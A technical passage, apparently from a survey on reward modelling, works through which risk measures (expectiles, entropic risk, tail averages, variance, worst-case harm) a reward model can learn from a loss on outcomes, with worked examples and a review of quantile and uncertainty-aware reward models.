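Because expectiles are sensitive to large outcomes, they are also sensitive to labelling errors. If graders mistakenly record 2% of A's outcomes as 100, the 95% quantile stays at 2, but the 95% expectile rises to 29.4. Expectiles are also harder to explain. Users and regulators can understand a 95% quantile as "harm stays below this level 95% of the time", but the 95% expectile has no equally plain reading.

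### Entropic risk

The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the certain harm that is exactly as bad. With the disutility $u(y)=e^{\gamma y}$, where $\gamma>0$ sets the aversion to risk, it equals

$$\rho_\gamma(Y)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Y}\big],$$

which finance calls *entropic risk*. By the revelation principle it is elicitable, since it is a one-to-one function of an expectation. A model can also learn it directly from the loss $e^{\gamma(y-r)}-\gamma(y-r)-1$. The expected loss has slope $\gamma-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma(Y-r)}]$, which is zero only at $r=\rho_\gamma(Y)$, and the loss is convex in the report.

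For A, entropic risk is 2 at every $\gamma$. For B, it is 3.4 at $\gamma=0.01$, 60.9 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 96.1 at $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is small, entropic risk is close to the mean plus $\gamma/2$ times the variance. A single output can therefore penalize spread, even though no loss elicits the variance itself.

Entropic risk is hard to estimate. At $\gamma=0.1$, a harmless outcome of B contributes $e^0=1$ to the average and a disaster contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many disasters the data happen to contain. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) considers the same kind of exponential average as the normalizing constant of an optimal policy. It calculates that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the exponent is 10 times the reward, a reasonably precise estimate takes about $10^{40}$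 samples. Entropic risk can even be infinite, as it is at every $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more when harm follows an exponential distribution with mean 2.

### Coherence

Since so many quantities are elicitable, developers need other grounds for choosing between them. Finance has had a standard list since 1999, when Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced *coherent* risk measures. *Expectile Quadrangle and Applications* (2023) states their four axioms for losses, and they carry over directly to harms $X$ and $Y$:

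- Monotonicity: if $X$ is at least as large as $Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain harm $c$ adds $c$ to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all harms by $\lambda\ge0$ multiplies the risk by $\lambda$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.

The severity-weighted average fails monotonicity, which makes it a bad training target on almost any view. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, which is easier to defend because some people think that doubling the size of a disaster makes it more than twice as bad. If every harm in B doubled, its entropic risk at $\gamma=0.01$ would rise from 3.4 to 12.0.

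Quantiles are not subadditive. Suppose a user receives three responses like B whose outcomes are independent. Each has a 95% quantile of 0. The chance that at least one causes harm is $1-0.98^3$, or 5.9%, so the 95% quantile of the total harm is 100. A developer who checked the responses one at a time would find no problem, although the total risk is over the limit. With a subadditive measure, the total risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks, however the outcomes depend on one another. For example, the expectiles of the three responses add up to 83.8, and the expectile of their total harm is 55.4.

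This guarantee applies only to harms that add up. If two pieces of medical advice are safe separately but dangerous together, the harm of following both isn't the sum of their separate harms, so subadditivity doesn't bound the combined risk.

### Expectiles as the only coherent choice

Ziegel proved that among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, the elicitable ones are the expectiles with $\tau\ge1/2$, which include the mean ($\tau=1/2$). Bellini and Bignozzi (2015), in *On elicitable risk measures*, reached the same conclusion by a different route, under weak technical conditions on the loss. They considered losses that reward accuracy, meaning that a report further from the truth never does better than a closer one on the same side.

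A rough argument for the result assumes that the quantity has an identification function $V(r,y)$, whose expected value is zero exactly when the report $r$ is correct. Consider gambles that end either a distance $a$ below some level $t$ or a distance $b$ above it. The value of such a gamble is $t$ when the odds of the better outcome equal $|V(t,t-a)|/|V(t,t+b)|$. Translation invariance means that this ratio can't depend on $t$, and positive homogeneity means that it can depend only on $a/b$. With monotonicity, this forces the size of $V$ to be proportional to some power $k$ of the distance between outcome and report, with one constant for outcomes above the report and another for outcomes below. Quantiles have $k=0$ and expectiles have $k=1$. Subadditivity requires $k=1$ and a constant above the report at least as large as the one below.

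Ziegel's own proof doesn't assume an identification function. It uses distributions with only two outcomes to show that a coherent measure that passes the mixture test must multiply the odds of the worse outcome by a constant that doesn't depend on those odds, as expectiles do. The theorem excludes only one coherent measure, worst-case harm, which passes the mixture test but has no loss function.

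More quantities qualify when some axioms are dropped. Given an increasing function $\ell$, a *shortfall risk measure* is the smallest $r$ for which $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y-r)]\le0$. Expectiles, entropic risk and quantiles all have this form, each with a different $\ell$. According to Wang and Ziegel's summary, Bellini and Bignozzi assumed only monotonicity and translation invariance and found that every elicitable measure is then a shortfall risk measure. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014), co-written by Ziegel, studies convex measures, a wider class than the coherent ones that includes entropic risk. It finds that convex measures that pass the mixture test are generalized shortfall measures, and it confirms the expectile result under weaker conditions than earlier work.

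Expectiles above $\tau=1/2$ aren't additive for risks that rise and fall together, a drawback that *What is the best risk measure in practice?* describes. Suppose a fault in a model causes a harm of 100 in 10% of cases, and in the worst fifth of those cases also causes a second harm of 100. The separate 95% expectiles are 67.9 and 27.9, which add up to 95.8, but the expectile of the total is only 81.4. The total is discounted for diversification even though neither harm ever offsets the other.

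New elicitable quantities are easy to construct. Brehmer observes that any loss whose expected value always has a single minimum elicits the report at that minimum. Ince and colleagues organized this idea in 2025 with losses that multiply an increasing convex function of the distance between report and outcome by a factor that penalizes over- and underestimation differently. Their construction covers the mean, quantiles, expectiles and shortfall risk measures, and allows new combinations. For instance, cubing the distance and keeping the 19-to-1 asymmetry gives a report of 38.4 for B. This quantity satisfies the first three axioms and isn't an expectile, so by Ziegel's theorem it must violate subadditivity. Designing a new loss therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's restriction, and the developer still has to explain what the resulting number means.

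A single output can also learn some quantiles whose probability level varies. If the level $\Lambda(r)$ falls as harm grows, the expected value of the identification function $\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-\Lambda(r)$ increases with the report, and integrating the function over reports gives a loss. But a falling level is the less natural choice for safety, since it requires less confidence about larger harms. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* identifies a condition under which one version passes the mixture test without a falling level.

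### Preferences that reweight probabilities

Many people treat a 2% chance of disaster as if it were larger. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, represents this with a function $h$ that distorts probabilities, where $h(0)=0$, $h(1)=1$ and $h$ never decreases. For harms that are never negative, the distorted average is

$$\rho_h(Y)=\int_0^\infty h\big(P(Y>x)\big)\,dx.$$

With $h(p)=p$, this is the mean. For B it equals $100\,h(0.02)$, so $h(p)=\sqrt{p}$ gives 14.1. An $h$ that is 0 up to 5% and 1 beyond it gives the 95% quantile, and the tail average also has this form. Unlike the expectile, all these measures are additive for risks that rise and fall together.

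Wang and Ziegel prove that only the mean and quantiles pass the mixture test. The square-root distortion fails it, for example, on a gamble with a 25% chance of harm 4 and no harm otherwise. The gamble's distorted average is $4\times\sqrt{0.25}=2$, the same as for a certain harm of 2. A 50/50 mixture of the two has harm above 0 with probability 0.625 and harm above 2 with probability 0.125, so its distorted average is $2\sqrt{0.625}+2\sqrt{0.125}\approx2.29$ rather than 2.

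The general proof follows the same pattern. It mixes a certain harm with a gamble of equal value that ends badly with probability $p$. If the gamble's share of the mixture is $s$, the mixture test requires

$$h(p)=h(p)\,h\big(1-s(1-p)\big)+\big(1-h(p)\big)\,h(sp)$$

for every $p$ and $s$ between 0 and 1. Both sides agree if $h(p)=p$. If $h$ is 0 for small probabilities, the equation makes it jump to 1 as soon as it leaves 0, which gives a quantile. If $h$ is strictly between 0 and 1 for all other probabilities, Wang and Ziegel show that it must be smooth and have slope 1 everywhere, so it is the mean. Distributions with three outcomes are enough for the proof, so even a coarse grading scale doesn't avoid the problem.

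Kou and Peng reached the same two quantities from economics. They added elicitability to David Schmeidler's axioms for preferences that allow distorted probabilities, which left only the mean and median shortfall. Wang and Ziegel trace the conflict to two kinds of averaging. Distorted averages are linear when quantiles are added level by level, but the mixture test pools probabilities instead, and only the mean is linear under both operations.

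The result extends to full rank-dependent utility, which also transforms the outcome by a function $u$. If $u$ is one-to-one, the problem is the same with $u(Y)$ in place of $Y$, so a single output can learn the preference only if $h$ is the identity or a step. The same restriction applies to the later version of prospect theory, in which people distort the probabilities of gains and losses separately, because a quantity that can't be learned for responses that cause only harm can't be learned for the larger class of responses either. A developer therefore can't get a reward model to reproduce how people feel about rare risks by training one output on outcomes, however much data there is.

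One way around this is for the model to report several numbers, to which a formula then applies the distortion. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) writes distorted averages as combinations of tail averages, for which a suitable loss exists if the model also reports quantiles. Another option is to use an expectile. For a response with two outcomes, the 95% expectile exactly equals the distorted average with $h(p)=19p/(1+18p)$. With more outcomes the two differ, because the expectile gives extra weight to outcomes above its own value, whatever their rank.

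### Reward models trained with the pinball loss

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used quantiles to describe the whole distribution of a response's scores. Dorka froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that other researchers had trained on preference comparisons, and used its internal representations as inputs to linear models. The training data came from eight datasets that rate responses on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 and at most 60,000 examples per attribute. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear models with the pinball loss, one for each quantile level from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%.

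A second network reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each attribute. The model then computes each quantile of the combined distribution as a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. Dorka trained the second network on preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score. Dorka calls the combined distribution a mixture, but averaging quantiles isn't the same as mixing distributions. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another is certain to score 1, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile level, whereas an even mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. Averaging can therefore erase the separate peaks that the method was meant to preserve.

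On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks if a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, Dorka's model scored as follows:

| Model | Base model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorka's quantile model | Llama 3 8B | 91.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 90.8 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Bradley–Terry model | Llama 3 8B | 83.6 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
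| HelpSteer2 | Nemotron-4 340B | 92.2 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

ArmoRM is the closest comparison, since it predicts the same attributes with squared error and combines them in a similar way. The quantile model scored 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM overall but 1.1 points lower on safety. Its larger lead over the Bradley–Terry model, which supplied the frozen representations, reflects the attribute data and the weighting network as well as the loss. RewardBench uses only the mean of the reported distribution, so it doesn't test the quantiles.

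Dorka's second experiment did use the distribution. Dorka trained two policies, again based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. One maximized the mean reward and the other maximized $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the aversion to low rewards. With harm as the negative of reward, this is the exponential disutility behind entropic risk. The risk-averse policy ended with higher values for the low-reward quantiles, from 5% to 25%, and a similar mean. Dorka shows this in a graph without giving the numbers, and the reward model that trained the policies also scored them. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can raise the lower quantiles that a reward model predicts. Fewer bad responses according to people or an independent grader would be stronger evidence.

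The grid of levels limits what such a model can detect. Response B causes its disaster 2% of the time, so with harm as negative reward, all 19 of its true quantiles are 0. Any average of them, including the exponential one, is therefore also 0, even though B's entropic risk at $\gamma=0.1$ is 60.9. A single output trained on the exponential disutility would have the right target for this purpose, but $\lambda$ would have to be fixed in advance.

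It is also unclear whose disagreement the quantiles describe. Dorka motivates them by noting that people have different values, so some find a response excellent and others find it poor. But Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same response to future work, and notes that preference datasets traditionally use majority-vote labels. The regressions learn how scores vary among responses that the frozen model represents similarly. That variation includes real quality differences that the representations miss and any noise in the grading. If two groups of users reacted in opposite ways to a response and the dataset recorded one consensus score, the quantiles couldn't show the split.

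The baseline in *Distributional Process Reward Models* also uses the pinball loss, but not every method with "quantile" in its name does. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its rank, meaning the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher, and then fit the policy with squared error. In their coding experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on LeetCode problems rose from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, which trains on preference pairs. The ranks describe variation between responses, so they don't measure the range of outcomes that one response can have. They also discard magnitude. A response with a harm of 100 and one with a harm of a million get the same rank if each is worse than everything the reference model produces.

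## Variance and tail averages: quantities that need a second output

The variance and the tail average both fail the mixture test, so a network with a single output can't learn either of them from outcomes. A network with two outputs can learn the variance if it also reports the mean, and it can learn a tail average if it also reports the quantile where that tail begins. However, some losses that look suitable train the two outputs toward the wrong values.

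### Variance from two averages

The variance equals $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-(\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$, and squared error can teach both of these averages. A model with outputs $m_1$ and $m_2$ can therefore train on

$$(m_1-y)^2+(m_2-y^2)^2.$$

For response B, which causes harm 100 with probability 0.02 and no harm otherwise, the best reports are 2 for the mean and 200 for the second moment $m_2$, which give a variance of $200-2^2=196$. By the revelation principle, the model can also report the mean $a$ and the variance $r$ directly. Replacing $m_2$ with $r+a^2$ gives the loss $(a-y)^2+(r+a^2-y^2)^2$, which Frongillo and Kash describe as perhaps the most natural example for this pair.

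Computing the variance from $m_1$ and $m_2$ works badly when the mean is large compared with the spread. If harm averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean square $m_2$ is 1,000,001. A 0.1% error in $m_2$ changes the computed variance by about 1,000, when the true variance is 1.

This argument doesn't carry over to the tail average. Fissler and Ziegel (2021) explain in *On the elicitability of range value at risk* that the mean and variance are a one-to-one recoding of two elicitable averages, whereas the revelation principle can't be applied to the quantile and tail average. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that a non-elicitable quantity could belong to an elicitable list only through such a recoding. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* refuted the conjecture by proving that the quantile and tail average are jointly elicitable.

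### Lowest expected losses

The variance and the tail average are each the lowest expected value of some loss, which statisticians call the *Bayes risk* of that loss. Under squared error, the best report is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance.

For the tail average at level $\alpha$, the loss is

$$L(a,y)=a+\frac{(y-a)^+}{1-\alpha},$$

where $z^+$ is again the positive part of $z$. This is the pinball loss divided by $1-\alpha$, plus the outcome $y$. The added $y$ doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is still the $\alpha$-quantile. The lowest expected value is the tail average:

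$$\text{tail average}=\min_a\Big\{a+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. To see why it holds, suppose exactly 5% of outcomes lie above the 95% quantile $a$. Dividing $\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^+]$ by 0.05 gives the average amount by which they exceed $a$, and adding $a$ gives the mean of those outcomes.

For response B at the 95% level, the expected loss for a report between 0 and 100 is

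$$a+20\times0.02\,(100-a)=40+0.6a.$$

For a negative report it is $40-19a$. The minimum is therefore 40, at $a=0$, which matches B's tail average and its quantile.

Both quantities fail the mixture test because of this minimum. A mixture uses a single report $a$ for both distributions, so its lowest expected loss is at least the weighted average of the two separate minima. It is strictly higher if the two distributions have different best reports, as they do in the earlier examples. The certain harms 0 and 10 have different means, and response B and a certain harm of 40 have different 95% quantiles.

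### The joint loss

Let $L$ be a loss that elicits a quantity $\Gamma$, such as the mean or a quantile. Frongillo and Kash prove that a model can learn $\Gamma$ together with the lowest expected value of $L$ from the loss

$$L^*\big((r,a),y\big)=L'(a,y)+H(r)+h(r)\big(L(a,y)-r\big).$$

The output $a$ is the reported value of $\Gamma$, and $r$ is the reported value of the lowest expected loss. The function $h$ must be positive and strictly decreasing, and $H$ is its integral. The term $L'$ can be any other loss that $\Gamma$ minimizes, or zero.

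The proof has two steps. The first holds $r$ fixed. The report $a$ appears only in $L'(a,y)+h(r)L(a,y)$. Since $h(r)$ is positive, the expected value of this sum is lowest only at $a=\Gamma(p)$, whatever $r$ is.

Next, set $a=\Gamma(p)$, so that the expected value of $L(a,Y)$ is its minimum $m$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $r$ is then $H(r)+h(r)(m-r)$. Reporting $r$ instead of $m$ changes it by

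$$H(r)-H(m)+h(r)(m-r)=\int_m^r\big(h(x)-h(r)\big)\,dx.$$

If $r>m$, then $h(x)>h(r)$ for every $x$ between $m$ and $r$, so the integral is positive. If $r<m$, the integrand is negative, but the integral runs from $m$ down to $r$, so it is again positive. So $r=m$ is the only best report.

Brehmer found a similar result independently in 2017, and Peter Grünwald had published a version in 1999 in work on data compression. The theorem leaves the developer free to choose $h$ and $L'$. These choices don't change the best reports, but they affect how easily a network learns them.

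### The tail average of response B

When harm is never negative, $h(r)=1/(1+r)$ is a convenient choice, with $H(r)=\log(1+r)$. Taking $L'=0$ gives the following loss for a quantile $a$ and a tail average $r$:

$$\log(1+r)+\frac{1}{1+r}\Big(a+\frac{(y-a)^+}{1-\alpha}-r\Big).$$

At the 95% level, the expected loss for B is $\log(1+r)+(40+0.6a-r)/(1+r)$ if $a$ is between 0 and 100.

| Reported quantile | Reported tail average | Expected loss |
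|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 13.77 |
| 0 | 100 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 40 | 3.86 |
| 100 | 40 | 5.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 |

The correct quantile and tail average together have the lowest expected loss. But while the model outputs a quantile of 100, a tail average of 100 has a lower loss than the correct value of 40. A model can therefore move away from the correct tail average before it learns the quantile.

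Any loss that elicits a quantile and its tail average together has to link the two outputs. If the loss were the sum of one part for the quantile and another for the tail average, the second part alone would elicit the tail average, which the mixture test rules out. Several quantiles don't need such a link, because each can have its own pinball loss.

An error in the quantile can only make the learned tail average too high. For a given $a$, the best $r$ is the expected value of $L(a,Y)$, which is lowest at the true quantile. If outcomes have a continuous density, this expected value is flat near the true quantile, so a small error in $a$ barely changes the best $r$. B has no such density, and its best $r$ is $40+0.6a$, so a quantile report of 10 raises the learned tail average to 46.

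Ties between quantiles are less of a problem for the tail average than for the quantile itself. At the 98% level, B's quantile can be any $a$ from 0 to 100, but the expected value of $L(a,Y)$ is 100 for all of them, so the tail average is still unique.

*Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full family of losses for harms with an upper tail. In that family, $h$ can be negative for some reports if the term $L'$ is strong enough to compensate. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* proves that, under smoothness and richness conditions, there are no other such losses.

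*Supplement to "Erratum"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) corrects an error in the original theorem, whose conditions were too weak for some sets of allowed reports. In their counterexample, converted to harms, the outcome is certain to be 0. The correct report of 0 for both outputs has a loss of −2, but an incorrect report, with a quantile of −2 and a tail average of 1.8, has a lower loss of −11.61. The part of this loss that plays the role of $L'$ favors wrong quantiles by itself. Frongillo and Kash's theorem excludes such cases because it requires the true quantile to minimize $L'$. The original theorem still holds if the model can report any two numbers, or any two where the tail average is at least as large as the quantile.

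### Why one output isn't enough

A model can learn the squared mean with one output by learning the mean and squaring it. The variance and the tail average require more than one output if the reports must be identifiable and the class of distributions is rich enough.

Suppose an elicitable list of reports determines the tail average, and two distributions have the same list. Every mixture of the two then has that list too, and therefore the same tail average. But if the two distributions had different quantiles, their mixture would have a higher tail average, so their quantiles must be equal.

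Any list that determines the tail average therefore also determines the quantile. A model can't learn how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are on average without also learning, at least implicitly, where the worst 5% begins. Similarly, any list that determines the variance also determines the mean. But two distributions can have the same quantile and different tail averages, or the same mean and different variances, so the quantile or mean alone is not enough. Frongillo and Kash show that the list must include a second number.

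### The number of outputs for other quantities

The same theorem gives the elicitation complexity of several other quantities:

| Quantity | Reports that suffice | Complexity | Example for response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | mean, variance | 2 | 196 |
| Tail average | quantile, tail average | 2 | 40 at the 95% level |
| Variantile | expectile, variantile | 2 | 273.8 at the 95% level |
| Weighted sum of $k$ tail averages | $k$ quantiles, the sum | $k+1$ | 70 for equal weights at 95% and 99% |
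| Weighted sum of the mean and $k$ tail averages | $k$ quantiles, the sum | $k+1$ | 21 for equal weights on the mean and the 95% tail average |
| Range value at risk | two quantiles, range value at risk | at most 3 | 25 between 95% and 99% |

These values assume identifiable reports and a rich class of distributions. The variance still has complexity 2 if harms are bounded and the developer requires a smooth, strictly convex loss. Frongillo and Kash don't establish this for tail averages, because the losses their theorem gives for them aren't strictly convex.

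The *variantile* is an asymmetric variance, which Frongillo and Kash define as twice the lowest expected value of the expectile loss. At $\tau=0.5$ it is the ordinary variance.

Weighted sums of tail averages can approximate the distorted averages that describe how people feel about rare risks. A closer approximation needs more outputs, but a weighted sum of ten tail averages needs only eleven. Adding the mean to the sum doesn't require another output. A developer who wants to penalize both average harm and the worst 5% of outcomes can therefore train two outputs, the 95% quantile and the combined penalty.

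*Range value at risk* averages the quantiles between two levels. Between 95% and 99%, it ignores the worst 1% of outcomes and averages the next 4%. For B, disasters make up all of the worst 1% and a quarter of the next 4%, so the range value at risk is 25. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo proposed this measure as a compromise between quantiles, which are robust to outliers, and tail averages, which are sensitive to severity. It is finite even when harms are so heavy-tailed that the tail average is infinite. But a disaster with a probability of 0.5% would fall entirely within the ignored 1%, however severe it was.

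Range value at risk is a difference between two lowest expected losses, so the joint loss above doesn't apply directly. The subtracted loss would have a negative weight, and training would push its quantile away from the correct value. Fissler and Ziegel found a loss for range value at risk together with both quantiles, which requires three reports instead of the four in an earlier approach. Frongillo and Kash's version keeps $h$ below some constant $c$ and adds enough of the subtracted loss to make its total weight positive. Reporting range value at risk with only one quantile isn't enough, because that pair fails the mixture test. It is still unclear whether some other pair of reports could determine it.

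The restriction on $h$ essentially rules out a homogeneous loss for the three reports, according to Fissler and Ziegel. With a homogeneous loss, rescaling all harms and reports, for example from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, would never change which of two models scored better.

Fissler, Liu and colleagues extend the idea to summaries of the worst outcomes other than the mean. If a summary is elicitable and has a loss that meets a monotonicity condition, a model can learn that summary of the tail together with the quantile. The expectile is one such summary. The worst 5% of B's outcomes are 40% disasters and 60% harmless, so their mean is 40 and their 95% expectile is 92.7. Because the summary must be elicitable on its own, and variance isn't, a model can't learn the variance of the worst 5% by adding only the quantile as a second output.

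### A plausible loss that fails

An engineer who wants a model to report a mean $a$ and a variance $r$ might reason that the variance is the average of $(a-y)^2$ and train $r$ to match it with squared error:

$$\big((a-y)^2-r\big)^2.$$

Frongillo and Kash warn against this loss, and a pass/fail outcome shows what goes wrong. Let the outcome be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The true mean is 0.1 and the true variance is 0.09, and with these reports the expected loss is

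$$0.9\,(0.01-0.09)^2+0.1\,(0.81-0.09)^2=0.0576.$$

But with $a=0.5$, both outcomes are 0.5 away from the report, so the squared distance is always 0.25 and reporting $r=0.25$ gives a loss of zero. On response B, the same loss teaches the model to report a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, instead of 2 and 196.

The loss is lowest when the squared distance varies least, which isn't the same as when its average is smallest. For two outcomes, the best $a$ is always their midpoint, however rare one of them is.

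Expanding half of this loss shows how close it is to one that works:

$$\tfrac12r^2-r(a-y)^2+\tfrac12(a-y)^4.$$

If harms are between 0 and 1, replacing the last term with $4(a-y)^2$ gives

$$\tfrac12r^2+(4-r)(a-y)^2.$$

This is the joint loss with $h(r)=4-r$, which is positive and decreasing for all variances possible on this scale. The true reports now have an expected loss of 0.356, and the false ones 0.969. The loss is also convex in the two reports, as long as both are between 0 and 1. Frongillo and Kash prove more generally that bounded outcomes allow strongly convex losses for the mean and variance. The loss isn't convex in the weights of a neural network, but it has no false local minimum in the outputs.

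### Training the mean first

The failed loss does work if the mean is already correct. The engineer can train $a$ on $(a-y)^2$, freeze it, and then train $r$ on $((a-y)^2-r)^2$. With $a$ fixed at the mean, $(a-y)^2$ depends only on the outcome, and training with squared error moves $r$ toward its average, which is the variance. In the pass/fail example, $a$ is frozen at 0.1 and can't move to 0.5, so the best $r$ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

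*What is the best risk measure in practice?* introduced the term *conditionally elicitable* for quantities of this kind. In the version that Fissler, Liu and colleagues use, a quantity is conditionally elicitable with a second quantity if the second is elicitable and some loss elicits the first among distributions that share a known value of the second. The tail average qualifies too. Once the quantile $a$ is fixed, a model can learn the tail average by minimizing squared error against $a+(y-a)^+/(1-\alpha)$.

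Everything that determines $a$ has to stay frozen while $r$ is trained. If both outputs use the same internal representation, training $r$ can change that representation and so shift the reported mean, even though the final weights for $a$ stay fixed. If the frozen mean is off by $d$, the second stage learns the variance plus $d^2$.

Two-stage training can succeed where no smooth joint loss exists. Frongillo and Kash give an example with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_4$, and two quantities to learn, $p_3$ and $p_1+p_2p_3$. A model can learn $p_3$ first. With that value fixed, $p_1+p_2p_3$ is the average of a number that equals 1 for the first outcome, $p_3$ for the second and 0 for the others, so the model can learn it next. But no twice-differentiable loss elicits the two together. Conditional elicitability is therefore a weaker requirement than joint elicitability,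 at least for smooth losses. The variance and the tail average meet both requirements.

### Reward models that report a mean and a variance

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with outputs of this kind. They started from 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and trained them on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores responses on attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, a new head outputs a mean $a$ and the logarithm of a standard deviation $s$, which define a normal distribution. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. They tried two training losses, only one of which elicits the variance.

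One loss draws a score from the reported normal distribution and applies squared error to the draw. The draw is $a+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise that is independent of the outcome. If the outcome has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(a+s\varepsilon-Y)^2=(a-\mu)^2+\sigma^2+s^2.$$

This loss is lowest at $a=\mu$ and $s=0$, whatever the true variance, because noise only makes the draw less accurate. For B, the model should report a standard deviation of 14, but training pushes $s$ to zero. Lou and colleagues derive the same effect from the gradient, and in their experiments $s$ shrank to about 0.01.

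The remaining spread may work more as an indicator of the model's familiarity with an input. The formula makes this plausible. If each input had its own adjustable $s$, gradient descent on $\log s$ would make $s^2$ shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training on that input. The spread would then depend on the amount of training and not on how much the outcomes varied, because $s$ and $\sigma$ appear in separate terms.

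The other loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed score under the reported normal distribution. Written with the variance $r=s^2$, and apart from constants, twice this loss is

$$\log r+\frac{(a-y)^2}{r}.$$

This is the joint loss for squared error with $h(r)=1/r$ and $H(r)=\log r$. It therefore elicits the mean and variance of any outcome with a finite, positive variance, even if its distribution is far from normal. For B, the expected loss is $\log r+(196+(a-2)^2)/r$, which is lowest at $a=2$ and $r=196$.

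Only the mean and standard deviation of the fitted normal curve are reliable, though. A normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 14 has a 95% quantile of 25 and a 95% tail average of 30.9, while B's are 0 and 40. It puts the probability of harm above 50 at 0.03% instead of 2%. It also gives a 44% chance of negative harm, which can't occur.

Lou and colleagues compared the two losses on RewardBench:

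| Training | From Skywork-RM | From Fsfairx-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single output per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Squared error on a draw | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The model trained on random draws scored best on RewardBench, even though its loss can't be used to learn the variance. RewardBench only tests which response gets the higher score, so a model can do well without learning the variance. Lou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the random draws, which may make the model more robust. Weight averaging may also have contributed, since the model trained on draws averages the weights of two training runs, which improved its score, while the likelihood model comes from a single run. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood model for their experiments on uncertainty.

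In those experiments, the model output larger variances for answers to multiplication problems with large numbers than for examples from its training data. Lou and colleagues treat the arithmetic as unfamiliar to the model and conclude that the variance can identify unreliable scores. But the model may not have learned the variance of outcomes. All three multiplication answers they print are correct, so competent graders should largely agree about them. A large variance for such answers seems more likely to reflect uncertainty due to gaps in the model's training, which Lou and colleagues also measure separately with an ensemble of models.

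The variance was still useful as a filter. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the scores were more accurate when Lou and colleagues discarded high-variance predictions. They also trained a policy with a penalty on responses whose variance exceeded a threshold. The policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons without the penalty, and more often with it. These results support using the variance as a warning sign, but they don't show that outcomes actually vary as much as a reported variance of 196 implies.

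### Difficulties with the likelihood loss

A loss can have the right minimum and still be hard for a network to minimize. In the likelihood loss, the slope for the mean is $2(a-y)/r$, so a large reported variance slows the learning of the mean. If a model reports a mean of 50 for B, the best variance for that wrong mean is 196 + 48² = 2,500, which counts the error in the mean as noise. The average slope for the mean is then 96/2,500, or about 0.04, compared with 96 under plain squared error.

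The opposite problem occurs when outcomes hardly vary. Response A always causes harm 2, so once the model outputs that mean, its loss is $\log r$, which falls without limit as $r$ approaches zero. A network that memorizes its training outcomes can lower its loss this way on any training input. If $r$ has shrunk to 0.01 and a similar response then causes a harm of 100, that one example adds 98²/0.01, or about 960,000, to the loss.

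The freedom in Frongillo and Kash's theorem offers a remedy for both problems. Choosing $h(r)=1/(r+c)$ for some positive constant $c$, and $L'(a,y)=(a-y)^2$, gives

$$(a-y)^2+\log(r+c)+\frac{(a-y)^2-r}{r+c}.$$

For variances of zero or more, this loss never falls below $\log c$, so shrinking the variance can't lower it indefinitely. The first term keeps the loss's slope with respect to the mean at least as large as under plain squared error, however large the reported variance. The best reports are still the exact mean and variance, including a variance of zero for response A.

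## Worst-case harm: why no loss on outcomes can teach it

A reward model can learn the variance or a tail average with a second output, but extra outputs don't let it learn worst-case harm. Worst-case harm is the maximum of the outcome distribution, which statisticians call its *upper endpoint*. Suppose response A always causes harm 2, and response C does too, except for a one-in-a-million chance of harm 1,000,000. C has a mean of about 3 and a 95% tail average of about 22, and both approach 2 as the disaster becomes rarer. Its upper endpoint is 1,000,000, and would still be 1,000,000 if the chance of disaster fell to one in a trillion. The upper endpoint depends on which harms are possible, not on how likely they are, whereas training on a loss weights every outcome by its probability.

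### Max-functionals

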